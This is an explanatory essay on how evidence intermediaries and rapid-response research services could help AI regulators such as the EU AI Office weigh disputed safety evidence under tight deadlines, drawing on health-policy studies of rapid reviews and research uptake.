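# Evidence intermediaries between AI safety research and regulators

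## What is an evidence intermediary, and why might an AI regulator need one?

An evidence intermediary is a person, unit or panel that finds, checks and explains research so that a public decision-maker can use it in time. Much of the experience with intermediaries comes from health policy, where the World Health Organization launched a network of them in 2005 (Scarlett, Forsberg and colleagues, *Indicators to evaluate organisational knowledge brokers*, 2020). AI regulators have a similar need, but the research available to them is less settled. Much of it is only months old, specialists dispute it, and the companies they regulate produce a good deal of it.

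In the European Union, the AI regulator already has a deadline for responding to formal expert warnings. The EU's AI Act covers, among other things, general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, recruited by the Commission, advises the office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), an article of the regulation that governs the panel, the office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to process it.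 It must either launch measures under the Act or close the alert.

Suppose such an alert reaches an official. It cites a preprint, a research paper released before peer review, in which an academic team reports that a model already on the market can complete a certain kind of cyber attack without human help. In its system card, the company's own report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, the developer rates the same ability well below the level of concern. The official calls two specialists. One thinks the academics gave the model hints that no real attacker would have, the other thinks the company stopped testing too soon, and both could be right.

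The preprint and the system card each rest on capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, including harmful tasks. Two teams can test the same model and get different results because they gave it different tools, more time or a slightly different version of the task, and an official can't tell from a summary which of these differences matters. Specialists have had trouble with these evaluations too. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods that the rules presuppose. It found that numerous jurisdictions required capability evaluations although it was unclear how anyone could carry them out both comprehensively and reliably, and that for many risks no test existed. The paper is old for this field, but the regulator's first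 formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, still included questions to developers about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

An intermediary would handle part of the official's problem. McMaster Health Forum's *Evidence intermediaries*, a short guide from a Canadian centre that does this work, divides the job into four tasks: eliciting the question, prioritising requests, coordinating the responses (often from several research units) and packaging them so that a decision-maker can understand them and gets them in time. Eliciting the question is hard because it has to be narrow enough to answer in the time available. Researchers can't answer "Is this model dangerous?" in two weeks, but they might be able to answer "Did the academics demonstrate an ability that the company's tests missed?"

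The same guide matches types of question to types of evidence. Data analysis, modelling and qualitative research help with understanding a problem, while choosing among remedies requires evaluations of what those remedies achieve. The preprint in the example provides evidence only about the problem. Even if all its results hold up, they don't show the official whether a particular safeguard would stop the attack, and a careful intermediary would say so on the first page.

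Intermediaries differ in how they work. A knowledge broker works mainly through personal contact, clarifying questions, finding experts and explaining results. Usage is loose, and Scarlett and colleagues also apply the term to whole organisations. A rapid-response service is a standing unit that answers decision-makers' questions with research summaries within hours to weeks; researchers in Uganda piloted one in 2010. Such a service may rely on rapid reviews, which omit or shorten some steps of a full systematic review to save time. A full systematic review uses a stated method to search for all the studies on a question and appraises each one. The official ultimately receives an evidence brief, usually a few pages long.

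Checking the evidence matters as much as summarising it, because the reader of a brief is unlikely to check it. In *What policymakers want*, Adam, Pagnossin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 British officials and scientific advisers about briefs on animal disease. Most wanted no more than a short account of the method. One said that nobody reads the assumptions at the end, and that "a policymaker doesn't see his role as quality assuring the work". The sample was small, and the interviewer was a knowledge broker for the Scottish research centre whose briefs many of them had read, so we can't infer from the interviews how common this attitude is. It does seem plausible for an official with a two-week limit.

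### Push, pull and exchange

In *Assessing country-level efforts to link research to action*, Lavis, Lomas and colleagues describe several ways that research reaches officials in health systems. In push efforts, researchers or their communications staff send findings to people who may not have asked for them. In pull efforts, officials look for research to inform a decision they already face. In exchange efforts, researchers and officials maintain a partnership and decide together what to ask and how to answer it.

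Push, which includes the panel's qualified alerts, is the right route for a risk that officials haven't noticed. Its drawback is that the sender chooses the finding. Lavis and colleagues give an example from hospital policy, where a systematic review found 15 studies comparing death rates in private for-profit and not-for-profit hospitals. All but one favoured the not-for-profit hospitals. Anyone who promoted for-profit hospitals by citing the one exception would have been citing a genuine result, but could still have done harm. Pushing a single preprint about an AI model carries the same danger, as does pushing a system card, which a company publishes in a form it chooses.

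Pull suits officials with deadlines. Lavis and colleagues mention a senior civil servant who has five minutes to brief a minister and can't wait for a researcher to volunteer the answer or for a partnership to develop. They count rapid-response units among the ways to make pull easier. The EU rules on alerts include a modest version of pull, because the office may require the panel member behind an alert to supply more information before it decides. But pull only works if the official knows what to ask and somebody is free to reply. Lavis and colleagues observe that five researchers who study an issue in a country can't take every phone call, and there are probably also few people who can judge a test of an AI model's hacking ability.

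Exchange is slow, and its benefits mostly appear when one of the other routes is in use. An official who has met both of the disagreeing specialists several times will learn more from their disagreement than one who has just found their phone numbers. *Testing Multiple Methods to Effectively Promote Use of a Knowledge Portal*, a study in health policy, describes existing relationships with policymakers as an asset of knowledge brokers, but notes that the evidence of brokers' effect varies between settings. Lavis and colleagues recommend using all the routes at once, though they admit that research supports many elements of their framework only indirectly.

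### Honest brokers and issue advocates

A specialist who reaches an official, by whatever route, may also have a view about what the official should do. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose how they enter policy and that the choice has consequences. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the options, often to one. An honest broker sets out the range of options and the evidence on each, and leaves the decision to the person in charge. In a later online series with the same title, Pielke likens the honest broker to a travel website, where people learn what they could do rather than what they should do.

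His scheme has two other roles. The pure scientist does not want to engage with policy, and may exist only briefly, in graduate school. The science arbiter uses scientific methods to answer decision-makers' factual questions. A review in American Scientist traces part of the scheme to two views of democracy. In one, which Pielke names after James Madison, experts use their knowledge to serve competing interests, as other advocates do. In the other, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options that decision-makers can choose from.

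The official with the alert first needs a science arbiter to say whether the model can complete the attack unaided. The official then needs an honest broker to set out what the office could do and what each option would achieve. Those options might include closing the alert, demanding the company's test records, running a new evaluation or requiring a fix. An issue advocate would push for one of these and choose evidence to support it.

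Pielke thinks open advocacy has a noble role in a democracy. He worries about the stealth issue advocate, who presents a preference as if it were a finding. "The research shows that this model is unsafe" is an example, because it combines a measurement of what the model can do with a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and the listener can't separate the two.

Some scholars doubt that honest brokers are possible. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, takes up Charles Lindblom's proposal for a different ideal. Lindblom argues that all analysis serves some constituency, so it is better to be a thoughtful partisan, who recognises this and still tries to help solve the shared problem. The objection has merit, because people who have spent years on AI risk rarely lack opinions about regulating it, and any list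 of options leaves some out. Pielke himself partly agrees. He thinks it is really difficult for one person to act as an arbiter or honest broker in a highly political setting, and he prefers committees. In practice, both camps would probably give an AI regulator similar advice, which is to consult several people with different leanings and have each of them declare those leanings.

### Three tests of useful advice

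An adviser can be honest and still not be useful. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reached decisions in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice has to pass three tests: salience, credibility and legitimacy. They also set out these tests in a shorter and better-known paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

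Credibility is whether the user sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevance, also called salience, is whether it bears on the choice in front of the user. Advice that comes too late or at the wrong scale is not relevant, however good it is. Legitimacy is whether the user sees the process behind the advice as unbiased, fair and properly attentive to the values and interests of the people concerned. All three are perceptions, so a company, a minister and a campaign group may judge the same brief differently. Laypeople can seldom check the science themselves, so they tend to judge credibility by who took part and which organisations stood behind the work.

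Cash and colleagues' main claim is that doing well on two tests doesn't make up for falling below the threshold on the third. Their example for relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, a later study of how the World Health Organization made policy on preventive malaria treatment, found the same pattern inside an expert committee. Technically good evidence did not secure universal agreement among the members, who also wanted evidence relevant to the policy question and cared about the fairness of the process.

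Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Bringing decision-makers in early helps experts ask relevant questions but can make the answers look political. The EU's scientific panel faces a similar trade-off. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that member states had pressed for national quotas, with at least one expert from each of them and 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Quotas presumably make the panel more legitimate in the smaller states. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and was giving his personal opinion, feared that the panel would miss out on the rare people with direct experience of testing advanced models. That would make it less credible, and Cash and colleagues offer no formula for weighing credibility against legitimacy. They argue that thresholds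 exist and shift from issue to issue but don't say where any of them lies, so the tests are useful as a checklist for an intermediary but poor for measuring one.

### What a regulator needs that other readers do not

A journalist or interested citizen reading the preprint mostly wants to know whether it is true and how much to worry, while the official needs an answer that connects to a legal power. According to Mondaq, when the office demands information from a model provider, it must state the legal basis and purpose, identify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the reply is insufficient, the office can take the separate step of evaluating the model itself. Calling the preprint "moderately convincing" gives the official little help with these decisions. The official can act on a brief which concludes that the preprint justifies asking for the developer's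 test logs but does not establish that the developer has broken a duty.

The official also needs the answer within two weeks, and waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. A partial answer on the ninth day is therefore more useful than a thorough one on the twentieth, provided that the intermediary states which parts are missing.

The intermediary should also keep a record of what it searched, what it left out and why, whom it consulted, and where they disagreed. The Commission can fine companies that break the Act or cut off their access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), so companies have strong reason to contest the evidence. A developer's lawyer may search the record for flaws months later, a level of scrutiny that few explanatory articles for the public face.

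A regulator could try to do all this with its own staff. Reuel and colleagues called for more technical expertise inside governing institutions, and an evidence intermediary can be a unit within the regulator. But AP reported that the AI Office's latest expansion was 38 people, who will monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. It seems unlikely that many of them could set aside their other work for two weeks to read up on one disputed test.

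### Where the intermediary's task ends

The intermediary does not do the research. If it ran its own test of the model to settle the dispute between the academics and the company, it would become a third side in the dispute it is supposed to report. This boundary is less firm in practice, and McMaster Health Forum still lists drawing a clear distinction between intermediaries and fast producers of evidence as work to be done.

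The intermediary does not audit the company either. An auditor examines a firm's records and conduct against a set of requirements and reports whether the firm meets them. That requires access to the firm, which an intermediary may not have. The intermediary can summarise an audit, explain how much the auditor was able to examine, and tell the official which questions the office could answer only by using its legal powers.

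The official has to weigh the risk against the drawbacks of acting, make the decision and answer for the result. But the official's job is hard to separate from the intermediary's. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, a study of how EU courts handle scientific uncertainty, notes that some scholars see the distinction between assessing a risk and managing it as blurring. In the example, someone has to settle how many hints make a test unrealistic, and how often an attack must succeed before it counts as an ability. An intermediary has to make such judgements when it writes the brief, but it can state each one next to the finding it affects and show how the answer would change if the official judged differently.

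## How does a rapid-response service answer a question in days, and what does speed cost?

The service that researchers piloted in Uganda in 2010 worked to deadlines much like the AI Office's two weeks. Its staff, at Makerere University in Kampala, took officials' questions about running a health system, such as how to govern it, organise care, pay for it or introduce a change. In *Feasibility of a rapid response mechanism to meet policymakers' urgent needs*, Mijumbi, Oxman and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure and the first 28 months. They knew of no other service like it in a low-income country. They cite an earlier study in Asia, which had concluded that such services might not be feasible for health-system questions because outside experts couldn't necessarily drop their other work for a request, and clarifying what an official wanted would take several rounds.

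### One request, step by step

A hypothetical official in Uganda's Ministry of Health is meeting donors in two weeks and wants to know whether national health insurance would work. The question is realistic because debate about health insurance tends to flare up around Ugandan elections, and the country was heading for one in 2011. The official phones, emails or speaks in person to one of the service's staff.

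The two of them start by working out what the question is. "Would it work?" could mean whether people would join, whether the scheme would raise enough money or whether poorer patients would see a doctor sooner. If the donors mainly doubt that people would join, the question might become one that researchers can look up, such as "In low-income countries that introduced national insurance, how many people without formal jobs enrolled?" The conversation only works with the person who wants the answer. Some requests came through a go-between who referred the staff's queries back to an unavailable superior, which was one reason the service never finished five requests.

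The staff then decide whether to take the question. It has to concern the health system, and the official has to need the answer within 28 days. They turn other requests away and suggest a better source. An official with a year to spare can ask for a fuller review, and turning that request away keeps the staff free for people who can't wait. After six months they widened the scope to include health technology assessments, which judge whether a drug, device or procedure is worth using. They also answered four questions on other topics, such as public health, to test their capacity.

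The staff search for existing systematic reviews, because somebody has already found and appraised the studies in them, and use other research where it helps. They appraise what they find and work out how it applies to Uganda. For the insurance question, they might point out that a scheme that deducts premiums from wages doesn't reach people without an employer.

Outside experts, in Uganda and abroad, then review the summary. Some wrote the research the staff have just read, and others are found through senior colleagues and contacts at institutions such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Someone who wrote the research will spot a misreading quickly but also has an interest in how the brief treats it, so one such reviewer probably isn't enough on a disputed question. The staff then write the brief, usually four pages at most, with clear key messages. The whole process takes no more than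 28 days. The team later turned its methods into a manual and a set of tools. Mijumbi-Deve, Kawooya and Sewankambo say in *Tools and resources for a rapid-response service* that other groups have found them helpful and easy to use, though this is the team's own account.

### When the answer is due in under five days

When an official needs an answer in less than five days, the service can't count on an outside expert to review the brief in time. A senior researcher on the service checks it, and the staff send it to the official straight away and get the outside review afterwards. They tell the official that they will send a corrected version as soon as possible if the expert's comments differ substantially from the brief.

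This gives the official something to use on time, with a warning that it is provisional. But the correction may arrive after the meeting. An official who has already quoted the brief to donors can't easily take it back, and an AI regulator that has closed an alert might find that even harder to reverse. The rule therefore suits decisions that the official can reopen. Mijumbi and colleagues do not report how often a correction followed, which anyone considering the rule would want to know before copying it. They do report that one question needed an answer within 24 hours, another within 48, and six more within five days.

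### The first 65 questions

Over the 28 months, 30 people brought the service 65 questions that were within its scope. Of them, 23 worked for the Ministry of Health or supported it. None worked in a district, although districts implement many of the ministry's decisions. One question came from the president of Uganda through a chain of senior officials. Governance was the most common topic, with 17 questions.

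Users gave the staff an average of 13 days to answer, and the most common deadline was 21 days. The staff returned 53 answers on time (81.5%) and seven late. Some delays were due to late outside reviews or to delivery through a third party, such as a secretary. Only two users said they were dissatisfied with the service, and both had received their briefs after the agreed date.

Before starting on a brief, the staff asked each user what they thought the answer was, what they planned to do without help and how confident they were. Users felt confident or very confident in their answer for only seven questions, and in their plan for 12. After receiving the brief, they said their answer had changed for 43 questions (66.2%) and their plan for 30 (46.2%). They felt confident or very confident about nearly all of the new answers and plans.

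These percentages count missing replies as no change. Among questions that received a reply, the answer changed for about 75% and the course of action for about 55%. The figures count questions rather than people, and two users asked 15 of the 65. Staff also prompted 11 of the questions during the pilot. Users most often wanted the evidence for meetings and debates with colleagues, superiors and donors, so a new "course of action" may sometimes have meant taking a different position in a meeting rather than adopting a different policy.

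The study has larger weaknesses too. The service's own team collected the feedback, and users who had just received free help may have been reluctant to say that it made no difference. Officials may also have changed course for other reasons, such as a conversation with the minister, and without a comparison group we can't tell how often. The figures also don't show that the new answers were better than the old ones, since a user can feel very confident about a brief that missed half the research. The study does show that a small university team could take urgent questions from a ministry and answer four out of five on time, which the earlier work in Asia had given reason to doubt.

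### What readers wanted from the brief

The format of the brief went through three versions. Between 2010 and 2013, the Ugandan team and colleagues in Norway asked eight readers, five of them from the Ministry of Health, to think aloud while reading a sample. One reader found the seven-page sample too long. Another compared its front page, crowded with key messages, logos and information boxes, to a billboard. Three readers dismissed the logos as advertising, while four thought they made the brief more credible. The team shrank the logos, cut the text in the boxes and kept to a limit of five pages. Four readers came back to compare the new version with an older one and were evenly split between them.

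All but one of the readers were frustrated that the brief made no recommendations. The team decided not to add any, arguing that recommendations reflect their writers' values and depend on matters outside the research, such as cost or politics, that a short brief on one question may not cover. This is the position of Pielke's honest broker or science arbiter. An AI regulator's staff would probably ask for recommendations too, so an intermediary that doesn't plan to make any should say so when it accepts the request.

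Eight people are enough to reveal most confusing layouts in a test of this kind. The test can't show how officials use a brief when a decision is due, because the team chose the sample topics and the readers had no decision to make.

### Why officials used the service

For *A Process Evaluation to Assess Contextual Factors Associated With the Uptake*, Mijumbi-Deve and Sewankambo (2017) interviewed 21 people, roughly half researchers and half policymakers, about what had encouraged or discouraged use of the Ugandan service up to 2014. Interviewees liked being able to reach a person with one call or email. One policymaker wanted somebody to discuss the question with and doubted that a robot could help with that. The service had started with a few users and expanded gradually, which kept it from promising more than it could deliver. Requests were urgent and came without warning, so its researchers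 needed time set aside for them and couldn't fit the work around other jobs.

The service could only partly control its reputation. It went by several names, including those of the projects that ran it, and one policymaker couldn't tell whether it was a permanent service or a temporary research project. Some officials saw it as neutral because it was based at a university. Others saw it as an outsider with little idea of how policy is made, and would have preferred an office in the ministry.

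Support from powerful people also helped, though the service could do little to create it. One researcher described a ministry director who, when another group offered help, asked what it could provide that the people at Makerere didn't. Interviewees thought officials would use such a service more often if they had to show that they had consulted research before proposing a policy.

The two researchers had set up the service themselves, and the principal investigator conducted the interviews. They sought out people who had used the service or knew how it worked, so the study can't explain why other officials stayed away. Mijumbi and colleagues' earlier records offer a clue, because questions came in bursts after staff promoted the service. Staff at a new service for AI regulators would probably have to promote it too, even if officials had said in advance that they wanted it.

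### Lebanon, Ethiopia and South Africa

WHO's Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research commissioned pilots of similar centres in Lebanon, Ethiopia and South Africa in 2016 and 2017. For *Paper 1*, Mijumbi-Deve, Kawooya and colleagues (2022) invited 30 of the researchers and policymakers involved to give interviews, and 16 agreed. The findings are the impressions of people who chose to take part, and the Ugandan group had an interest in the results because it had trained and advised the centres it was evaluating. The interviews are still informative about what went wrong.

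The South African team aimed to complete a full rapid synthesis for its first user in two weeks. While reading the research, the team found that parts of his question were missing or unclear, and it went back to him several times. It later dropped its target of a finished product in 15 days and started with smaller responses. Another user reported that the first answer came slowly but the second took about two weeks, while a third user still wanted answers faster. Some officials asked questions about day-to-day operations that research could not answer, and the researchers struggled to turn these into questions they could look up. A policymaker who had attended the team's training asked much clearer questions.

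The Ethiopian centre received more than 20 questions and had the resources to answer only some of them. It also suffered from staff turnover at the ministry, where the secretary of a key advisory group left before the next meeting. All three centres relied on researchers who did this work part-time or on top of their usual jobs, an arrangement the Ugandan interviewees had warned against.

One researcher described a problem that an AI safety service would face constantly. An official had asked about clubs that help people with HIV keep taking their medicine, and about 70% of the information came from reports by funders and by Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that devised the clubs. These reports might not count as rigorous by academic standards, but without them the researcher would have had to tell the official that hardly anything existed. Similarly, a developer's system card may hold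 most of the available test results for a new AI model. An intermediary that excludes the card on principle may have little left to summarise, so it will usually have to include it and state plainly who wrote it.

### Searching fewer databases

None of these studies compared the services' briefs with full reviews of the same questions, so evidence on how speed affects accuracy has to come from research on rapid reviews in general. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication for a full systematic review. A service with 28 days must either draw on reviews that others have finished or leave steps out. Researchers disagree about which steps to leave out. Tricco, in *Proceedings of the 8th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2015), found 50 different methods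 in 100 articles, which often did not report what the reviewers had done. *Paper 2*, a 2022 guide by members of a methods group on rapid reviews, acknowledges that there are few data to guide the choice.

Searching one database instead of several is among the most common ways to save time. Marshall and colleagues simulated its effect on 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews in health. Each review contained a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of several studies into one odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event, such as death or recovery, between two groups of patients. The researchers deleted the studies that the shortcut would have missed and recalculated the odds ratio.

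Of the shortcuts, searching only PubMed, a free index of medical research, changed the results least. The odds ratio moved by less than 5% in 81% of the reviews. In about 10%, it moved by 20% or more, or no usable data remained. Limiting the search to the last five years left no studies in 48% of the reviews, and relying on the largest trial alone shifted the odds ratio by 30% or more in 34%. A five-year limit would matter much less for AI models, because the relevant tests are often only months old.

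The simulation overstates how many studies the PubMed shortcut would find, because it assumes that a search would retrieve every relevant study in the index. Marshall and colleagues cite a check of 120 reviews in which PubMed's main component contained 92.3% of the relevant articles but the reviewers' own search terms retrieved only 72.6%. But the studies missing from PubMed tended to be weaker, and losing a weak study sometimes improves an answer. About 65% of the missing studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they assigned patients to groups, compared with 49% of the studies in PubMed.

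A changed number doesn't always change the conclusion, and estimates differ on how often it does. Marshall and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 60 Cochrane reviews in which conclusions were likely to change in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the shortcut. A later paper, which shares some authors with that reanalysis, gives 2% to 5% for the reanalysis and one other study. The two papers may be counting different things, such as any loss of certainty in one and only reversed conclusions in the other.

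### Using one screener instead of two

After a search, someone has to read hundreds or thousands of abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones. In a full review, two people do this independently so that each can catch what the other misses. Using one person instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The paper also reports a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and pairs missed 3%.

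Single screeners vary widely in how many relevant studies they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) gathered four evaluations covering 23 single screenings. The median screener missed 5% of the relevant studies, but individual results ranged from none to 58%. A service that uses one screener therefore needs to know how good that person is. It also matters whether the missed studies would change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, a 2023 study, mentions two evaluations that checked this. In one, which used software to put the likeliest abstracts first, single screening changed no conclusions. In the other, it changed them substantially in three of six screenings.

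Having one person screen papers is safer when the reasons for rejection are clear. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes a rule that lets one person reject an abstract only if it fails on several criteria or on a fairly objective one. Reviewers using this rule kept 98% to 100% of the relevant studies. For AI evidence, a fairly objective criterion would be whether the team tested a particular model, rather than whether the test was realistic.

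A service can also save time by adding people rather than cutting checks. For several reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic, Cochrane passed the abstracts to an online crowd, which finished each batch in about 48 hours. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* reports that the crowd wrongly rejected four of 109 studies. The crowd did less well on a more complicated subject, finding 109 of 123 eligible studies for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of a psychological treatment. The reviewers blamed the difficulty of the topic and a training module with only five practice records. A general crowd would probably have similar trouble with specialised AI research.

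### Combining the two shortcuts

Services short of time are likely to both shorten the literature search and have only one person screen the results. Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, tested that combination on three topics for which Cochrane teams were doing full reviews. For each topic, three people separately screened the results of a short PubMed search and checked reference lists. The researchers then showed the Cochrane teams the evidence from only the studies found this way and asked whether their conclusions would still stand.

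| Topic | Studies in the full review | Found by the three screeners | Effect on the conclusion | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma | 3 | 3, 3 and 3 | None | 2.1 |
| Early or delayed hormone treatment for advanced prostate cancer | 10 | 4, 5 and 6 | Same conclusion, less certainty | 6.5 |
| Unconditional cash payments to poor households | 21 | 8, 9 and 10 | Same conclusion with less certainty in one case, no conclusion possible in two | 22.6 |

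For the two bigger topics, each person read only about 1% of the abstracts that the Cochrane team had read. None of the nine quick reviews would have led to the opposite conclusion, and a brief that admits it can't reach a conclusion is less dangerous than a brief that gets it wrong. But the test covered only three topics, and the quick reviews had an advantage because the Cochrane teams had supplied some key studies to start the search. In the lymphoma case, these were two of the three studies the screeners had to find. The prostate result instead understates how well quick reviews can do, because the search took place before two of the studies could have turned up.

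The cash-payment topic did worst mainly because PubMed contained only seven of its 21 studies. The others were in journals outside the index or in grey literature (reports not published in academic journals). Affengruber and colleagues think that a brief extra search for grey literature would probably have found more of them. AI safety evidence is much more like this topic than like drug trials, because it appears as preprints, system cards, institute reports and blog posts, and no single index covers them all. An intermediary that searched only journals would finish quickly but miss most of what the regulator needs to know, so it should search several kinds of sources before it tries to save time on other steps.

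### Leaving out the outside reviewer

There is much less research on the remaining shortcut, skipping outside review. Affengruber and colleagues say that outside reviewers often point out studies a Cochrane team has missed, and suggest that such reviewers might also have caught some of the studies missing from the nine quick reviews. But they did not test this, and the comparisons of shortcuts described above measured only whether people found the right studies. An outside reviewer can also notice a misread study, an omitted known dispute or an overstated finding in a brief, so skipping the review could lead to errors that these comparisons did not measure.

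Late reviews were one reason Makerere's answers were late. The service's rule for urgent requests is a reasonable compromise between skipping review and waiting for it, but it assumes that an expert will be free soon afterwards. For AI models, some of the few qualified experts work for the developer, so an intermediary should find its reviewers before requests come in.

### How much error would decision-makers accept?

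Comparisons between finished rapid reviews and full ones are fairly reassuring. Abou-Setta, Jeyaraman and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, found nine such studies. In one, two British bodies had judged the same 21 medicines or technologies, one with a rapid method and the other with a full review. Their main conclusions, to accept or reject, were similar in 20 cases. A later comparison of 16 pairs, cited by Marshall and colleagues, found important differences in two. However, agreement is more likely when the answer is yes or no. Different teams also wrote the reviews, so we can't tell from these studies which shortcut caused a difference.

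Whether two errors in 16 is acceptable depends on who needs the answer. In *Trading certainty for speed*, Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who decide health policy or write clinical guidelines. They recruited through 57 organisations and invited respondents to forward the survey, and 325 people from 33 countries gave usable answers. Each read up to three scenarios, about an expensive new drug for a chronic infection, a vaccine against a cancer and a set of heavily marketed heart drugs. In each scenario, a full review would take 18 months and be completely reliable, while a rapid review would take three months and might be wrong. Respondents chose the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept, from 0 to 50%.

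The median answer was 10%, so most wanted a rapid review to agree with a full one at least nine times in ten. The median was the same for the drug and the vaccine but fell to 6.5% for the heart drugs, for which the scenario mentioned existing alternatives. The middle half of answers lay between 5% and 15%, though some people would accept no extra risk and others would accept 50%.

Both Marshall and colleagues and Affengruber and colleagues use that figure as a benchmark for their results. It deserves some caution because the survey sample was not random, no full review is perfect, and only 19 respondents worked in regulatory agencies. Respondents were also thinking of a review that takes three months. An official who needs an answer within days is choosing between a brief and no brief, and might reasonably accept more risk. Marshall and colleagues make a similar point about situations where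 a full review is impossible.

People also don't always accept the shortcuts that do least harm. *Fit for purpose*, a 2017 study based on interviews with eight users of reviews, reports that they found limited searches and single screening the most acceptable ways to save time. The same two shortcuts left the Cochrane team unable to draw a conclusion about cash payments in two cases out of three. Users may be thinking of drug questions, for which this combination works fairly well. An intermediary can't expect them to know that the shortcuts work better for some topics than others, so it has to tell them which ones it took and how those probably affect the answer on their topic.

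The risk of legal challenge is a further reason for regulators to be careful. Marshall and colleagues advise using fuller methods for decisions such as drug licensing, and note that bodies that write guidelines may have to defend their work in court. A review that may be challenged there has to look complete as well as be right, because a missing study can undermine confidence in the review even if including it would not have changed the conclusions. The AI Office could sensibly use a brief from a nine-day search to decide whether to ask a developer for its test logs, and commission a fuller search before it fines anyone.

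## Do such services change what decision-makers do?

The Ugandan study of changes in answers and plans had no comparison group. Randomised trials create one by choosing at random who gets the help. If the two groups later behave differently, the help is probably the reason.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as a change. Suppose an intermediary sends a brief to the official with the disputed AI preprint. The official might only read it, change their mind about whether the model can complete the attack unaided, cite the brief in a memo defending a choice already made, or demand the developer's test logs instead of closing the alert. The developer would notice only the last of these. Studies of "research use" have measured all four outcomes, often under the same name.

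Much of the evidence comes from five studies, none of them about AI safety, and only three of them measured anything close to a decision. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) compared a knowledge broker with cheaper ways of getting research to Canadian public health departments. The SPIRIT trial, described in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019), tested training for staff and leaders at six health policy agencies in Sydney. For *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues put researchers in touch with offices in the US Congress. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about research findings. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*,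 DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) asked US cities whether they had kept using the ideas tested in the cities' own trials.

| Study | Reading or attending | Beliefs | Citing or reported use | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbins and colleagues | Engagement with the broker | Not measured | Self-rated use of research in one recent decision | Number of recommended programmes in place |
| Williamson and colleagues | Whether staff looked up research | Confidence in using research, and value placed on it | Self-reported use, by purpose | Not measured |
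| Crowley and colleagues | Not measured | Value placed on research | Research language in bills | Not measured |
| Hjort and colleagues | Attendance at a session | Estimates of a policy's effect | Not measured | Whether the town sent tax reminders |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Whether the city kept using the tested message |

### Reaching the official

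An evidence service can change decisions only if officials use it. Hjort and colleagues worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research about tax collection and did not invite 937 others. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so most of them didn't hear the research. That turnout is still respectable, because the session competed with other training and with the chance to meet fellow politicians, and some mayors never received the invitation.

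Dobbins and colleagues also had trouble getting every department to take part fully, although they offered more support. Their brokers contacted each department at least once a month, offered a visit of one or two days and invited staff to a regional workshop. About 70% of the departments received the full service. Half of the rest took part to a limited extent, and the others did not engage at all.

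Good attendance and positive feedback may not show that a service changes what decision-makers do. All six SPIRIT agencies completed the year-long programme of 14 activities, and 95% of the workshop participants who answered said they would probably use what they had learned. Williamson and colleagues started the programme in two agencies at a time, six months apart and in random order, and used the agencies still waiting as a comparison. Staff in the programme reported reading more original research, by 0.27 points on a scale that went up to 2. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.59, which includes no effect.

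### Changing beliefs

Officials who see research often change their minds. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then learn the result of one of four trials by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions. Some officials received the result free, so the experiment was not limited to those willing to give up tickets.

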